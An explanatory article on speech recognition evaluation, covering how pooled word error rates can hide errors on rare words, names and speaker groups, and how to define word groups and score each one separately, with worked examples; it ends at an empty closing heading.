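# Pooled word error rates in speech recognition, and the rare-word and subgroup errors they hide

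## Word error rate and why common words dominate it

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text for dictation software, video captions, voice assistants and call-centre transcripts. To measure how well a recogniser works, testers compare its output with a human transcript of the same recordings, called the reference. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, call it the field's workhorse metric.

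Most tests report a single figure, the pooled word error rate (WER), which weights every word in the test set equally, regardless of the word or the speaker. Common words make up most of any recording. A new version of a recogniser can therefore get much worse at surnames or drug names, or at one group of speakers, while the pooled WER stays the same.

### Aligning the output with the reference

Suppose a caller says "call doctor Okafor before noon on Friday" and the recogniser returns "call the doctor oak before noon Friday" (an invented case). Both have seven words. Anyone who compares them position by position finds five mismatches out of seven, because the extra "the" pushes the next words one place along. Yet the output has most of the sentence right. The scorer has to line the two up first, leaving gaps where a word is missing or surplus:

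| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | call | – | doctor | Okafor | before | noon | on | Friday |
| Output | call | the | doctor | oak | before | noon | – | Friday |
| Error | | insertion | | substitution | | | deletion | |

An output word with no counterpart in the reference is an insertion, a reference word with no counterpart in the output is a deletion, and a mismatched pair is a substitution. This sentence has one of each, and three errors over seven reference words give a WER of 42.9%. The misrecognized surname is probably the word the caller cares about most, but it adds the same amount to the WER as the missing "on".

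A program aligns the two word sequences by finding the fewest edits that turn the reference into the output. This number is called the minimum edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. The program fills in a grid in which each cell holds the fewest edits needed to align the first few reference words with the first few output words. It can reach a cell by skipping a reference word, adding an output word, or pairing the two, and it chooses whichever gives the lowest total. The chosen moves that lead to the final cell form the alignment.

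The standard scoring program is sclite, from the US standards institute NIST. By default it gives a correct word a weight of 0, an insertion or deletion 3, and a substitution 4. Because a substitution weighs less than a deletion plus an insertion, one misrecognised word normally counts as one error. sclite uses the weights only to choose the alignment with the lowest total, and then counts every error as one. For example, suppose the last two words of a five-word reference appear as the first two words of a five-word output, and nothing else matches. Five substitutions would have a total weight of 20, while three deletions and three insertions would have 18, so sclite reports six errors where an unweighted count finds five. Such cases are uncommon, but they are a reason to score two versions of a system with the same program.

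Ties between alignments are a bigger nuisance. In *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems*, Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2025) give an invented example with the reference "some things are worth noting" and the output "something worth nothing period". If every edit counts equally, eleven different alignments have the minimum of five errors. Some of them treat "worth" as correct and others as a mistake. The pooled word error rate is 100% for all eleven, so the ties don't affect it, but they leave it unclear which words were wrong.

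### The formula, and why it can pass 100%

Write S, D and I for the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N for the number of reference words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* calculates the word error rate for an utterance from CallHome, a collection of telephone conversations. With six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion over 13 reference words, the rate is 76.9%.

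People quote WER as a percentage, but it can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. The recogniser can substitute or delete each reference word at most once, so S and D together never exceed N, but it can insert any number of words the speaker never said. In *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005) objected to WER partly because a rate that can exceed 100% is hard to interpret.

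Word error rates can exceed 100%. In *BaltiVoice* (2026), the recogniser Whisper-small scored 159.19% on Balti recordings before any training on Balti, because it produced words that were not in the reference. After training on Balti speech, it scored 24.78%. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Qwen2-Audio, a current voice model, reached 224.4% on incomplete Japanese recordings, generating text well beyond what the audio contained.

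Insertions also matter at ordinary error levels. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) splits the WER of current dictation systems into extra words (insertions), wrong words and missing words. On English speech in a quiet room, scored against the script, Gemini had 3.7% extra words, 2.1% wrong words and 1.1% missing words. On the other languages in the same test, most of its errors were wrong words, at 7.8% against 0.9% extra words. An insertion corresponds to no reference word, so assigning it to a group of words is a matter of convention.

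### A few thousand words fill most of a transcript

The denominator, N, includes every occurrence of a word. If the speakers in a test say "the" ten times, that adds ten words to N but only one to the vocabulary. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a picnic that has 16 running words and 14 distinct ones, because "the" occurs three times. The gap widens quickly with length. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, has roughly 2.4 million running words and only 20,000 distinct ones.

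Those occurrences are spread very unevenly across distinct words. In English, about 0.3% of distinct words account for half of all running words, a figure cited in *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*. In *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?*, Nation (2006) measured the concentration in a million words of written British English. He counted word families, which group a headword with its inflected and derived forms, such as "add", "added" and "addition". The first thousand families on his frequency lists covered 77.86% of the running words, and the first three thousand covered about 90%. Words on none of his lists made up 35% of the distinct words but 2.65% of the running words.

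Speech is at least as concentrated in common words. *Vocabulary Demands of Informal Spoken English Revisited* (2022) examined about 625 million words of dialogue from films, television programmes and soap operas, and found that two to three thousand word families covered about 95% of the running words. That 95% includes proper names, interjections, acronyms and transparent compounds, which the study assumes the listener already knows. These made up nearly 6% of the film and television dialogue and about 11% of the soap operas. The assumption is generous for a speech recogniser, since names are among the words it is most likely to get wrong.

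Common words also dominate the test data that speech researchers use. LibriSpeech, a large set of audiobook recordings, is one of the most widely used benchmarks. In *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Le, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that the 5,000 most common words in its training recordings accounted for 90% of all word occurrences. The other 209,200 distinct words made up the remaining 10%. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a language has a fairly fixed stock of words like "a" and "of", while new names and technical terms keep appearing as researchers collect more speech.

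### Share times rate

What this does to the pooled figure follows from a short piece of algebra. Sort the reference words into groups so that each one belongs to exactly one group, and assign every error to exactly one group as well. Let group g have N_g reference words and E_g errors. The pooled WER is all the errors over all the words:

pooled WER = (E_1 + E_2 + …) / N

Multiply and divide each term by its own group's word count:

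pooled WER = (N_1/N) × (E_1/N_1) + (N_2/N) × (E_2/N_2) + …

The first factor in each term is the group's word share, the fraction of all reference words that belong to it. The second is the group's own WER. So the pooled WER is the average of the group WERs, weighted by word share. The derivation also holds when the groups are speakers, recording conditions or test sets.

Le and colleagues reported a baseline recogniser's WER on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, both pooled and split between rare words, meaning those outside the 5,000 most common, and all other words. Rare words made up 5,800 of the 52,600 reference words, or about 11%. Their WER was 14.1%, against 2.4% for the rest. Weighting the two rates by their shares of the reference words gives 0.89 × 2.4 + 0.11 × 14.1, or 3.69%. The reported pooled WER is 3.65%, and rounding in the published rates is enough to explain the difference.

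In that test, rare words made up a ninth of the words and over two-fifths of the errors, so the pooled figure does reflect errors on rare words. Common words dominate it in a narrower sense. They make up most of the words, so a change in their error rate moves the total far more than an equal change in the rate for rare words.

If a group makes up a share p of the words and its WER changes by d percentage points, the pooled WER changes by p × d, provided nothing else changes. A group with 7% of the words has to get about 14 points worse to add one point to the total. That is a realistic share for rare words. In *TARQ*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that words occurring less than once per million made up about 7% of their calibration data. They also found that quantised models (compressed versions that store each number in fewer bits) lose more accuracy on rare words than on common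 ones.

When p and d are both large, the improvement shows in the pooled WER without a breakdown. Le and colleagues also tested voice-assistant commands, in which contact names and other listed words made up 13.4% of the reference words. Giving the recogniser the list of words to expect, a technique called contextual biasing, cut the WER on those words from 48.3% to 12.8%, and the pooled WER fell from 14.36% to 9.29%.

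Common words get more weight because word error rate counts every occurrence, but there are other ways to average. McCowan and colleagues compared two ways of averaging the share of words a recogniser got right. On a set of telephone conversations, the average was 63% when each occurrence counted equally and 54% when each distinct word did. The lower figure is consistent with the recogniser doing worse on rare words. Averaging over distinct words also has a drawback, because a surname said once counts as much as every "the" in the test combined.

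### A loss that leaves the total unchanged

Consider an invented test with 10,000 reference words, 700 of them rare, and two versions of the same recogniser.

| | Reference words | Errors, version 1 | WER, version 1 | Errors, version 2 | WER, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 9,300 | 279 | 3.00% | 258 | 2.77% |
| Rare words | 700 | 175 | 25.00% | 196 | 28.00% |
| All words | 10,000 | 454 | 4.54% | 454 | 4.54% |

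Version 2 makes 21 more errors on rare words and 21 fewer on common ones, so the pooled WER stays at 4.54%. The error rate on rare words rises by three points, while the rate on common words falls by less than a quarter of a point because there are thirteen times as many of them. Someone who dictates patients' surnames might well notice the loss, but a user who dictates ordinary sentences would hardly notice the improvement.

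Two different things can hide a loss like this, and they call for different remedies.

One reason a loss on rare words is easy to miss in the pooled WER is that rare words are a small group. If errors on common words stay at 279 and errors on rare words rise from 175 to 196, the total is 475 errors and the pooled WER rises by 0.21 points to 4.75%. A reviewer may put such a small change down to chance. A larger test can settle whether it is real.

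The other is that gains elsewhere offset the loss, as in the table. A larger test doesn't help here, because the pooled difference really is zero. The only way to find the loss is to split the errors by group. If errors on common words had fallen a little further, to 240, the pooled WER would have dropped to 4.36% and version 2 would have looked like an improvement.

The pooled WER can stay the same even when a large group's error rate rises, if another group's rate falls. For example, two groups of speakers might each supply half the words in a test, both with a WER of 6%. If one group's rate rises to 9% and the other's falls to 3%, the pooled WER is still 6%.

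Aksënova and colleagues imagine two voicemail transcribers, one with a pooled WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong and another with a pooled WER of 3.5% that gets almost all of them right. Few people would choose the first, despite its lower WER. The example is hypothetical, but Borgholt and colleagues argue that gains in published results often come from frequent words that carry little meaning.

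### Why the field kept one number

Pooled WER is simple, a program can compute it quickly from any pair of transcripts, and it lets laboratories compare systems directly. The roughly yearly contests sponsored by the US defence research agency ARPA made it easy to see which ideas had reduced errors, and researchers still compare systems by WER. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets by average WER. Researchers have long wanted a measure that gives "Tuesday" more weight than "of". According to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, they broadly agree that it would be an improvement but have struggled to find one that suits every application. Reporting a separate WER for each group of words avoids this problem, because researchers have to decide only which words belong together, not how much weight each one deserves.

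## Choosing which words count as rare

To split the pooled WER into common and rare words, researchers define rare words by their frequency in the language at large, by their frequency in the recogniser's training data, by a fixed share of running text, by whether they are names, or by a list that a user supplies. The choice of definition changes which words are in the rare group, and therefore the group's word share and WER.

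Take an invented dictation, "Grace lost the gyroscope password in Peschiera" (a town on Lake Garda).

| Definition | Words that count as rare |
|---|---|
| Less than once per million words of general English | gyroscope, Peschiera |
| Outside the 5,000 commonest words in LibriSpeech's training recordings | gyroscope, password, Peschiera |
| In the rarest 1% of LibriSpeech text | Peschiera |
| Names | Grace, Peschiera |
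| A user's own list, here of colleagues and products | Grace, gyroscope |

The first two rows use approximate word frequencies, but each row gives a different set of rare words. "Password" is an everyday word that seldom appears in the old books LibriSpeech is drawn from, and "Grace" is a name spelled like a common noun. If the recogniser gets only "Peschiera" wrong, its miss rate on rare words (the share it substitutes or deletes) is 50%, 33%, 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on the row.

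### Frequency in the language or in the training data

Linguists often express a word's frequency as a Zipf score, a logarithmic scale:

Zipf score = 3 + log10(occurrences per million words)

A word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and one that occurs ten times per million scores 4. "The", at roughly one word in twenty, scores about 7.7. A cut-off at 3 is the same once-per-million threshold that gave Wang and colleagues their 7% word share. A tester can also use several bands, such as below 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and above 5, to see where error rates start to rise.

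This definition doesn't depend on any recogniser, so two laboratories with different systems can score the same groups of words. But it does depend on the texts used to compile the frequency list, and it doesn't reflect what a particular recogniser has learned. A system trained on hospital dictation may have had thousands of examples of "metoprolol", even though the word is rare in general English.

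Defining rare words by their counts in the training data gives a more direct test of whether a recogniser fails on words it was seldom trained on. Sudo, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM-Biasing*, compared each word's error rate with how often it occurred in the training data. OWSM, an open speech model, had its highest error rates on words that occurred fewer than 50 times. Of the distinct words, 90% occurred fewer than 100 times, while some, such as "the", occurred more than 100,000 times.

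Larger models make fewer errors on rare words, but the ratio of rare-word WER to pooled WER hardly changes. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, the small version of OWSM had a WER of 15.5% on a frequency-based list of rare words and a pooled WER of 3.9%. A version with fifteen times as many parameters had 10.6% and 2.6%, and the still larger Qwen-Audio had 8.4% and 2.0%. In all three, the rare-word WER is about four times the pooled WER.

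Several teams reuse the 5,000-word rule from Le and colleagues. Liu, Peng and Chng (2025) applied it to Whisper Large-v3 in *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation*. Rare words made up about a tenth of the reference words in both LibriSpeech test sets, a convenient size for a group because it leaves more than 5,000 reference words to score. In the cleaner set, Whisper's WER was 9.86% on rare words and 1.94% on the rest. In the harder set, it was 17.55% on rare words and 3.39% on the rest.

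The rule is less meaningful away from LibriSpeech. OpenAI trained Whisper on a different and far larger collection of speech, so the 5,000-word list is only a rough guide to which words were scarce in its training data. *PMF-CEC* (He and Toda, 2025) applied the same rule to other recordings, and the share of rare words rose to 18% for voice-assistant commands and 27% for flight bookings. The flight figure is probably high because words that are common in flight enquiries are scarce in audiobooks. A tester who applies the list to a new subject may end up measuring errors on that subject's everyday vocabulary.

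### A fixed share of the text

Another approach is to sort words by frequency and split the list where the running total of occurrences reaches a chosen share of the text. The tester then knows roughly how large each group will be and needs only a large body of text, not an outside frequency list.

Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025) grouped words by frequency in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, a study of language models that read a recogniser's whole output and rewrite it to remove errors. They counted every word in LibriSpeech's transcripts and its much larger collection of book text. They put the most common words, which together made up half the text, in one bin, the words that made up the next 49% in a second, and those that made up the last 1% in a third. They then counted substitutions on LibriSpeech's harder test set, before and after correction.

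| Bin | Distinct words | Examples | Substituted before correction | Substituted after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (50% of text) | 83 | the, see, down | 1.35% | 1.08% |
| Medium (next 49%) | 59,244 | before, know, gyroscope | 4.48% | 3.47% |
| Rare (last 1%) | 913,464 | peschiera, schulberg's | 58.82% | 49.92% |

The recogniser got more than half of the rarest words wrong, and half were still wrong after the correction model was applied. These rates count only substitutions, which made up about 80% of the recogniser's errors, so they are not full group WERs. The counts behind the table imply about 629 rare reference words, or 1.2% of the test set. These words accounted for 370 of the recogniser's 1,852 substitutions, or a fifth.

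The size of the gap depends heavily on where the tester draws the line between common and rare words. If every word outside the 83 most common counted as rare, the rare group would include the whole medium bin, and its substitution rate on the same transcripts would be about 5.8% instead of 58.8%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees either one labelled only "rare words" can't tell whether the recogniser struggles with half the text or a hundredth of it.

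A strict cutoff for rare words isolates the worst failures but leaves few words to count. In a test of 10,000 words, the rarest 1% would be about 100 words. A looser cutoff gives a steadier error rate but mixes very different words. The medium bin runs from "before" to "gyroscope", and a recogniser is unlikely to handle those two words equally well. Using several bins avoids the need for a single cutoff, provided each bin holds enough words.

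### Names and supplied lists

Many people who ask about rare words want to know about names, but the two groups overlap less than one might expect. Koch and colleagues sorted the same 1,852 substitutions by part of speech with an automatic tagger. The recogniser substituted 661 proper nouns, or 11.94% of them, compared with 2.93% of verbs. Since it substituted only 370 words in the rarest bin, at least 291 of the wrong proper nouns came from the two more frequent bins. The tagging is imperfect, but a gap that large suggests that a test limited to the rarest 1% would miss many wrong names.

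Names are hard to pick out in a reference transcript, and capital letters are the obvious clue. According to Speech Technology's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*, NIST used case-sensitive scoring in three languages as a proxy for performance on proper nouns in its OpenASR21 evaluation. The proxy is rough, at least in English, which also capitalises "I" and the days of the week. In the 106 dictated messages in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, only 156 of the 327 words capitalised in mid-sentence are names. The researchers instead wrote an explicit rule, which identified 183 name words, so relying on mid-sentence capitals would have missed at least 27 of them.

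They then compared how often each system transcribed names and other words correctly. All thirteen set-ups, covering eleven systems, did worse on names, by 0.6 to 9.7 percentage points. Deepgram had the largest gap, with 81.4% of name words correct against 91.1% of other words, though it ran without its custom vocabulary option. Names were only 183 of the 10,776 reference words (1.7%), so even Deepgram's gap adds only about 0.2 points to its pooled WER.

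The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 16.7 points, and all the messages come from one reader. On the quiet-room recordings, which have 123 name words, no system had a gap clearly above zero. The study is therefore better evidence that a pooled WER can hide a large name gap than that most current systems have one.

Rare words are easier to choose when a dataset already labels its names. In recordings with labels for people, organisations and places, He and Toda counted all the labelled names as rare words. These names made up 5.13% of the reference words, and the recogniser's WER was 26.52% on them and 6.90% on everything else. A tester can also restrict the group to one kind of name, such as the street names in Together AI's *how speech models fail*.

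Defining rare words by a list from the user, such as a phone's contacts, a clinic's drug names or a firm's products, comes closest to how people use a recogniser. Such a list can take little work to compile. For a university course on pattern recognition, He and Toda ran text-recognition software over the lecturer's slides. They kept the words that the 5,000-word rule counted as rare or that occurred fewer than 15 times in the course's training recordings. The resulting lists covered 8.42% of the words in the test lectures. A lecturer could supply slides like these before speaking, so a real system could have the same information.

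Lists can also produce extreme results. *A Dataset for Evaluating ASR on Specialized Vocabulary* introduces 18.7 hours of English and Portuguese speech, with separate error rates for domain terms and ordinary words. In some subsets, all the specialist terms are outside the recognisers' known vocabulary. Speech Technology reports error rates of 88% to 90% on the jargon in the hardest sets, and 6% to 19% on ordinary words. The dataset's makers chose difficult material, so those rates are a poor guide to how often a typical user would meet such failures. The rates also depend on the list, which would differ between clinics or firms. Results on a private list can help in deciding whether to adopt a system, but they are nearly useless for comparing published systems.

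### Frequency as a stand-in for importance

Testers usually care about rare words because they expect those words to carry more of the meaning. *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* (Huang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared frequent, infrequent and rare words in speech recognisers and in a brain-to-text system, which turns a person's brain activity into text as they try to speak. Every system did markedly worse on the less frequent words. Newer model designs and pre-training on unlabelled speech lowered the error rates, but a substantial gap between frequent and infrequent words remained.

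Besides checking whether each word was exactly right and how many of its characters had changed, Huang and colleagues measured how far the wrong word was in meaning from the right one, and how well a language model could recover the right word from the surrounding words. Errors on infrequent words distorted the meaning more. Their poster gives the example of a system that turned "straighten" into "street". They also contrast two systems with the same average word error of 0.158, only one of which spread its errors evenly across word frequencies. The distances in meaning come from language models, so they estimate the damage to the text but don't show how much trouble a reader would have with it.

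Frequency is still a poor measure of any single word's importance. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, but dropping it from a doctor's note can reverse an instruction. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are common too, and confusing them can also matter. Conversely, one LibriSpeech passage contains the spelling "awk'ard", which the recogniser in Koch and colleagues' test transcribed as "awkward". This counts as an error on an unusual word, although few readers would mind it.

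In *Generating Task-Pertinent sorted Error Lists for Speech Recognition*, Galibert, Ben Jannet and colleagues tested how closely an error's frequency matches its importance for one task, finding names in transcripts of radio broadcasts. They ranked the errors made by five recognisers, and by a combination of the five, in two ways. One ranking counted how often each error occurred, as WER does. The other used ATENE, which estimates how much harder an error makes it for a program to find and classify the names. For the ten top-ranked errors, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

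Their results are also evidence against relying on names alone. The named-entity WER, the group WER for words inside names, leaves out errors in the neighbouring words, which can lead a program to miss a name or find one that isn't there. In a system that extracts names from calls, a wrong "in" before a town's name may matter as much as a wrong letter in the name itself. ATENE includes the two words on either side of each position, and earlier work found that it tracked success at finding names better than either ordinary WER or the named-entity WER.

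Frequency is still useful because a program can compute it for every word without human judgement, and because error rates rise as words get rarer. A tester who knows which words matter should list them, including the common ones, and score that list alongside the frequency groups. A test of a prescription dictation system, for instance, needs one group for drug names and another for numbers, units and "not".

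### Fixing the definition before scoring

With five definitions of "rare" and a few cut-offs for each, someone comparing two versions of a recogniser can often find a definition under which the preferred version wins. The name gaps in *Beyond Word Error Rate* show how easily this happens by chance. Taken one at a time, six of the thirteen gaps had confidence intervals that excluded zero, but only Deepgram's gap remained clear after the researchers corrected for making thirteen comparisons. Trying many definitions of "rare" calls for the same correction, but readers can't make it without knowing how many the tester tried.

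The remedy is to write the definition down before scoring any system. A usable definition gives the frequency list or text used for the counts, the cut-off, and the treatment of spelling variants, since these details affect which group a word falls into. For example, Koch and colleagues count possessives such as "schulberg's" as separate words, while a tester who strips the ending would count them with the name's other occurrences. For a supplied list, the definition is the list itself and the date it was finalized.

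A tester should also avoid choosing words because the recogniser got them wrong. Some of those errors happen by chance, because of a cough or an unclear recording of one word. If a group contains only words that version 1 missed, version 1 has a miss rate of 100% on it, so version 2 will look better even if the two are equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rare-word WER over all the rare words, including those that Whisper had already recognised correctly, although they generated extra pronunciations only for the ones it had got wrong.

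If the results suggest a better definition of "rare", the tester can use it, but should also report results under the original definition and test the new one on recordings that were not used to choose it.

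## Counting errors and words for each group

Once a tester has settled which words belong to which group, splitting the word error rate takes six steps:

1. Normalise the reference and the output by the same rules, so that capitals, punctuation and abbreviations don't count as errors.
2. Align the two texts.
3. Label every reference word with its group.
4. Assign each substitution and deletion to the group of the reference word.
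5. Assign each insertion by a rule chosen beforehand.
6. Add up each group's errors and reference words over the whole test set, and divide the errors by the words.

Scoring programs differ in how much they normalise text. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) reports that the Python package Jiwer does very little normalising by default and splits words at spaces, so it counts "Friday" and "Friday." as different words. Accented names can also fail to match, because a computer can store "Å" as one character or as an "A" followed by a separate ring, and the two look identical on screen. The word list needs the same normalising as the transcripts, because an entry "O'Brien" will never match a reference word that has become "obrien". Normalising doesn't deal with spelling variants or mistakes in the reference, which need a separate check.

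In step 6, the tester should add up the counts across recordings before dividing. Averaging the rates of separate recordings would give a short recording with one rare word as much weight as a recording with twenty, and a short recording may contain no rare words and so have no rate.

### A worked passage

Suppose a clinic gives its recogniser a list of six words to expect: Okafor, Adeyemi, Munday (a colleague), warfarin, metoprolol and ramipril. A doctor dictates this note:

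> Dr. Okafor saw Mrs. Adeyemi on Friday. She stopped the warfarin and will start metoprolol on Monday after her scan.

The recogniser returns:

> Doctor oak a for saw Mrs. Adeyemi on Friday, she stopped warfarin and will start metoprolol on Munday after her scan ramipril.

Normalising puts both texts in lower case, removes the punctuation and expands "Dr." to "doctor". The reference then has 20 words, and four of them are on the clinic's list. The alignment contains six errors:

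| Reference | Output | Error | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| okafor | oak | substitution | listed |
| – | a | insertion | other |
| – | for | insertion | other |
| the | – | deletion | other |
| monday | munday | substitution | other |
| – | ramipril | insertion | listed |

Here each insertion goes to the group of the inserted word. "Munday" is on the list, but the recogniser wrote it in place of "Monday", so the error belongs to the other words. The totals are:

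| Group | Reference words | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed words | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Other words | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| All words | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30% |

A common mistake is to divide the two errors on listed words by all 20 reference words. The result, 10%, is the group's contribution to the pooled WER of 30%, not its own error rate.

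The alignment has ties, because "oak", "a" and "for" could each be the substitution for "Okafor". The choice doesn't affect the group totals, since all three are ordinary words. It would if the clinic's list also included an Oak ward. Pairing "Okafor" with "oak" would still give a listed-word WER of 50%, but pairing it with "a" or "for" would make "oak" an inserted listed word and raise the rate to 75%.

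Moe and Roald's software can go through every alignment with the fewest errors, so a tester can average the group counts and see how much they vary. Borgholt and colleagues instead choose one alignment by comparing the letters inside words, which favours pairing "Okafor" with "oak". They scored how well each method paired similar stretches of text. On Whisper's transcripts of TED talks, their method scored 90.3% and a standard word-level aligner scored 72.7%. Their method is about a hundred times slower, but this matters little for a test set of ordinary size.

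### Which group gets an insertion

The rule in the worked passage comes from Le and colleagues, who separated the words in each recording that were on its biasing list, the words the recogniser was to expect, from those that weren't. They called the error rate on listed words the biased WER (B-WER) and the rate on all other words the unbiased WER (U-WER). An inserted word counts towards B-WER if it is on the list and towards U-WER otherwise. Many later studies of contextual biasing have adopted this split.

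This rule assigns every error to exactly one group, so the group rates combine to give the pooled WER. It also counts a "ramipril" that nobody said against the listed words. But when a recogniser breaks a name into pieces, the rule splits the errors between groups. "Oak a for" is a single misheard surname, yet two of its three errors count against the other words.

A tester could assign each insertion to the group of the reference word before it. In the worked passage, "a" and "for" would then count against "Okafor", and "ramipril" against "scan". The listed-word WER would be 75%, the other-word WER 18.75%, and the pooled WER still 30%. However, the inserted drug name would no longer count against the drug names.

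Another way to handle a broken-up name is to count it as one error. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) counts "some of us" in place of "summer's" as one substitution, where the standard method counts three errors. The same approach would leave four errors in the clinic note and a pooled WER of 20%. It matches how a reader would see the mistake, but the result isn't comparable with an ordinary WER.

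Some tests count errors and words only inside names. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of professional speech, does this by marking the names in the reference. A false name elsewhere in the recording falls outside the marked text, so it doesn't count as a name error.

Frequency groups need a rule for inserted words that aren't real words. A fragment such as "metoprol" isn't on any frequency list, so a program that looks it up will probably put it in the rare group. The same fragment would count towards U-WER in a listed-word test, because it doesn't match the entry "metoprolol". Speaker groups don't have this problem when each recording has one speaker, because every insertion belongs to that speaker.

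The remaining option is to leave insertions out, which gives the miss rate:

miss rate = (substitutions + deletions in the group) / (reference words in the group)

In the clinic note, the miss rate is 25% for the listed words and 12.5% for the others. Unlike a WER, it can't exceed 100%. The two rates combine to 15% for the whole note, so they don't account for the pooled WER of 30%.

Many studies report recall, the share of listed words that the recogniser got right, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Others count whole names instead of single words. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026), a name is correct only if every word in it is correct. If the recogniser gets "Grace" right and "Okafor" wrong, the miss rate is 50% counted by word and 100% counted by name. *ContextASR-Bench* (2025) reports both a word error rate for names and a miss rate for whole names, which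 aren't directly comparable.

### Names that nobody said

A recogniser given a list of expected words can insert words from the list that are absent from the audio. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) defines this as over-biasing. A miss rate doesn't count these insertions. If the scorer checks only whether each listed word appears somewhere in the output, a recogniser could get a miss rate of zero by adding the whole list to the end of every transcript.

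Real systems make milder versions of this mistake. Taguchi, Kubo and Charakorn (2026), in *BaLEEN*, tested several ways of giving a recogniser a list of keywords, using synthetic speech made from Wikipedia sentences. The version with the lowest miss rate also tended to add a stray piece of text to the end of its transcripts:

| Version | Keyword miss rate | Pooled WER |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 43.34% | 10.36% |
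| Lowest miss rate | 38.59% | 11.19% |
| Lowest pooled WER | 39.55% | 8.18% |

Someone choosing by miss rate alone would gain one point on keywords and give up three points of WER on the whole transcript.

Drexler Fox and Delworth (2022), in *Improving Contextual Recognition of Rare Words with an Alternate Spelling Prediction Model*, varied how strongly a recogniser favoured listed names in recordings of company earnings calls. They looked separately at listed words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the recogniser's training data. With no preference for the list, it missed 77.5% of these words and had a pooled WER of 13.23%. A mild preference lowered these to 71.7% and 13.19%. The strongest preference lowered the miss rate to 58.2% but raised the WER to 13.64%, which they attribute to the recogniser outputting listed words that weren't spoken. A rise of 0.4 points may be acceptable for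 searching transcripts for names, but perhaps not for publishing the transcripts.

Lists can do much more harm when they contain the wrong words. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) gave recognisers lists of 250 words that didn't include the rare words in the recording. For one system, the B-WER on earnings calls rose from 18.73% to 28.98%, mostly because of inserted words, which a miss rate doesn't count. For a second system, which uses only the most relevant list entry at each point, it rose to 21.99%. In *Think Before You Transcribe* (2026), an entirely irrelevant list raised the pooled WER of the speech model Kimi-Audio from 7.2% to 13.7%. A test that supplies only words the speaker says can't detect this kind of failure.

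B-WER doesn't catch every harm from a list either. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* gives results for a speech model on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, with and without a list in its prompt:

| List | B-WER | U-WER | Pooled WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.41% | 1.40% | 2.41% |
| 100 words | 8.84% | 1.60% | 2.42% |
| 500 words | 10.83% | 5.25% | 5.99% |

With 100 words, the gain on listed words almost exactly offsets the loss on the others, so the pooled WER barely changes. With 500 words, B-WER rises by less than half a point while U-WER nearly quadruples. Inserted listed words would have raised B-WER more, so most of the extra errors must be ordinary words that the model replaced or dropped, or unlisted words that it added.

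To catch listed words written in place of ordinary ones, a tester can calculate precision, the share of listed words in the output that the speaker really said. The output of the clinic note contains five listed words, and two of them, "Munday" and "ramipril", are false. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Some studies combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

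Here it is 67%. *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (2025) reports recall, precision, F1 and an error rate over all characters. Recall and precision are more useful separately, because a system that misses names and one that invents them can have the same F1. A tester who wants few figures could report B-WER, U-WER, the miss rate and the number of false listed words, all from one alignment.

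### Why the denominator comes from the reference

Every error rate in the breakdown should divide by the number of words in the reference. Precision divides by the number of words in the output, so it doesn't count rare words that the recogniser missed.

Suppose speakers say 100 surnames in a test. Version 1 of a recogniser gets 40 right and replaces the other 60 with ordinary words, such as "oak" for "Okafor". Version 2 gets 70 right and replaces 10 with the wrong surname and 20 with ordinary words.

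| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surnames missed, out of 100 in the reference | 60% | 30% |
| Surnames in the output | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong surnames, out of those in the output | 0% | 12.5% |

Version 2 misses half as many surnames as Version 1, but a tester who picked the surnames from the output would conclude that Version 2 was worse, because Version 1 would appear to make no mistakes on surnames.

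This can happen by accident when a tester runs a name-finding program on the recogniser's transcripts or looks up the frequencies of the words in them. *PROFASR-BENCH* avoided it by using a language model to find the names in the reference text. Taking the groups from the reference also gives both versions the same denominator, so a difference in their rates comes only from their errors.

The output-based figure is still useful as a measure of precision. Drexler Fox and Delworth found that, without a list, one version of their recogniser correctly recognised 5.9% of the listed words that were absent from its training data. Of the new words it wrote, only 7.6% were correct. Readers need to know which words each percentage is a share of, or they may take the two figures for conflicting estimates of the same thing.

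### Adding the groups back up

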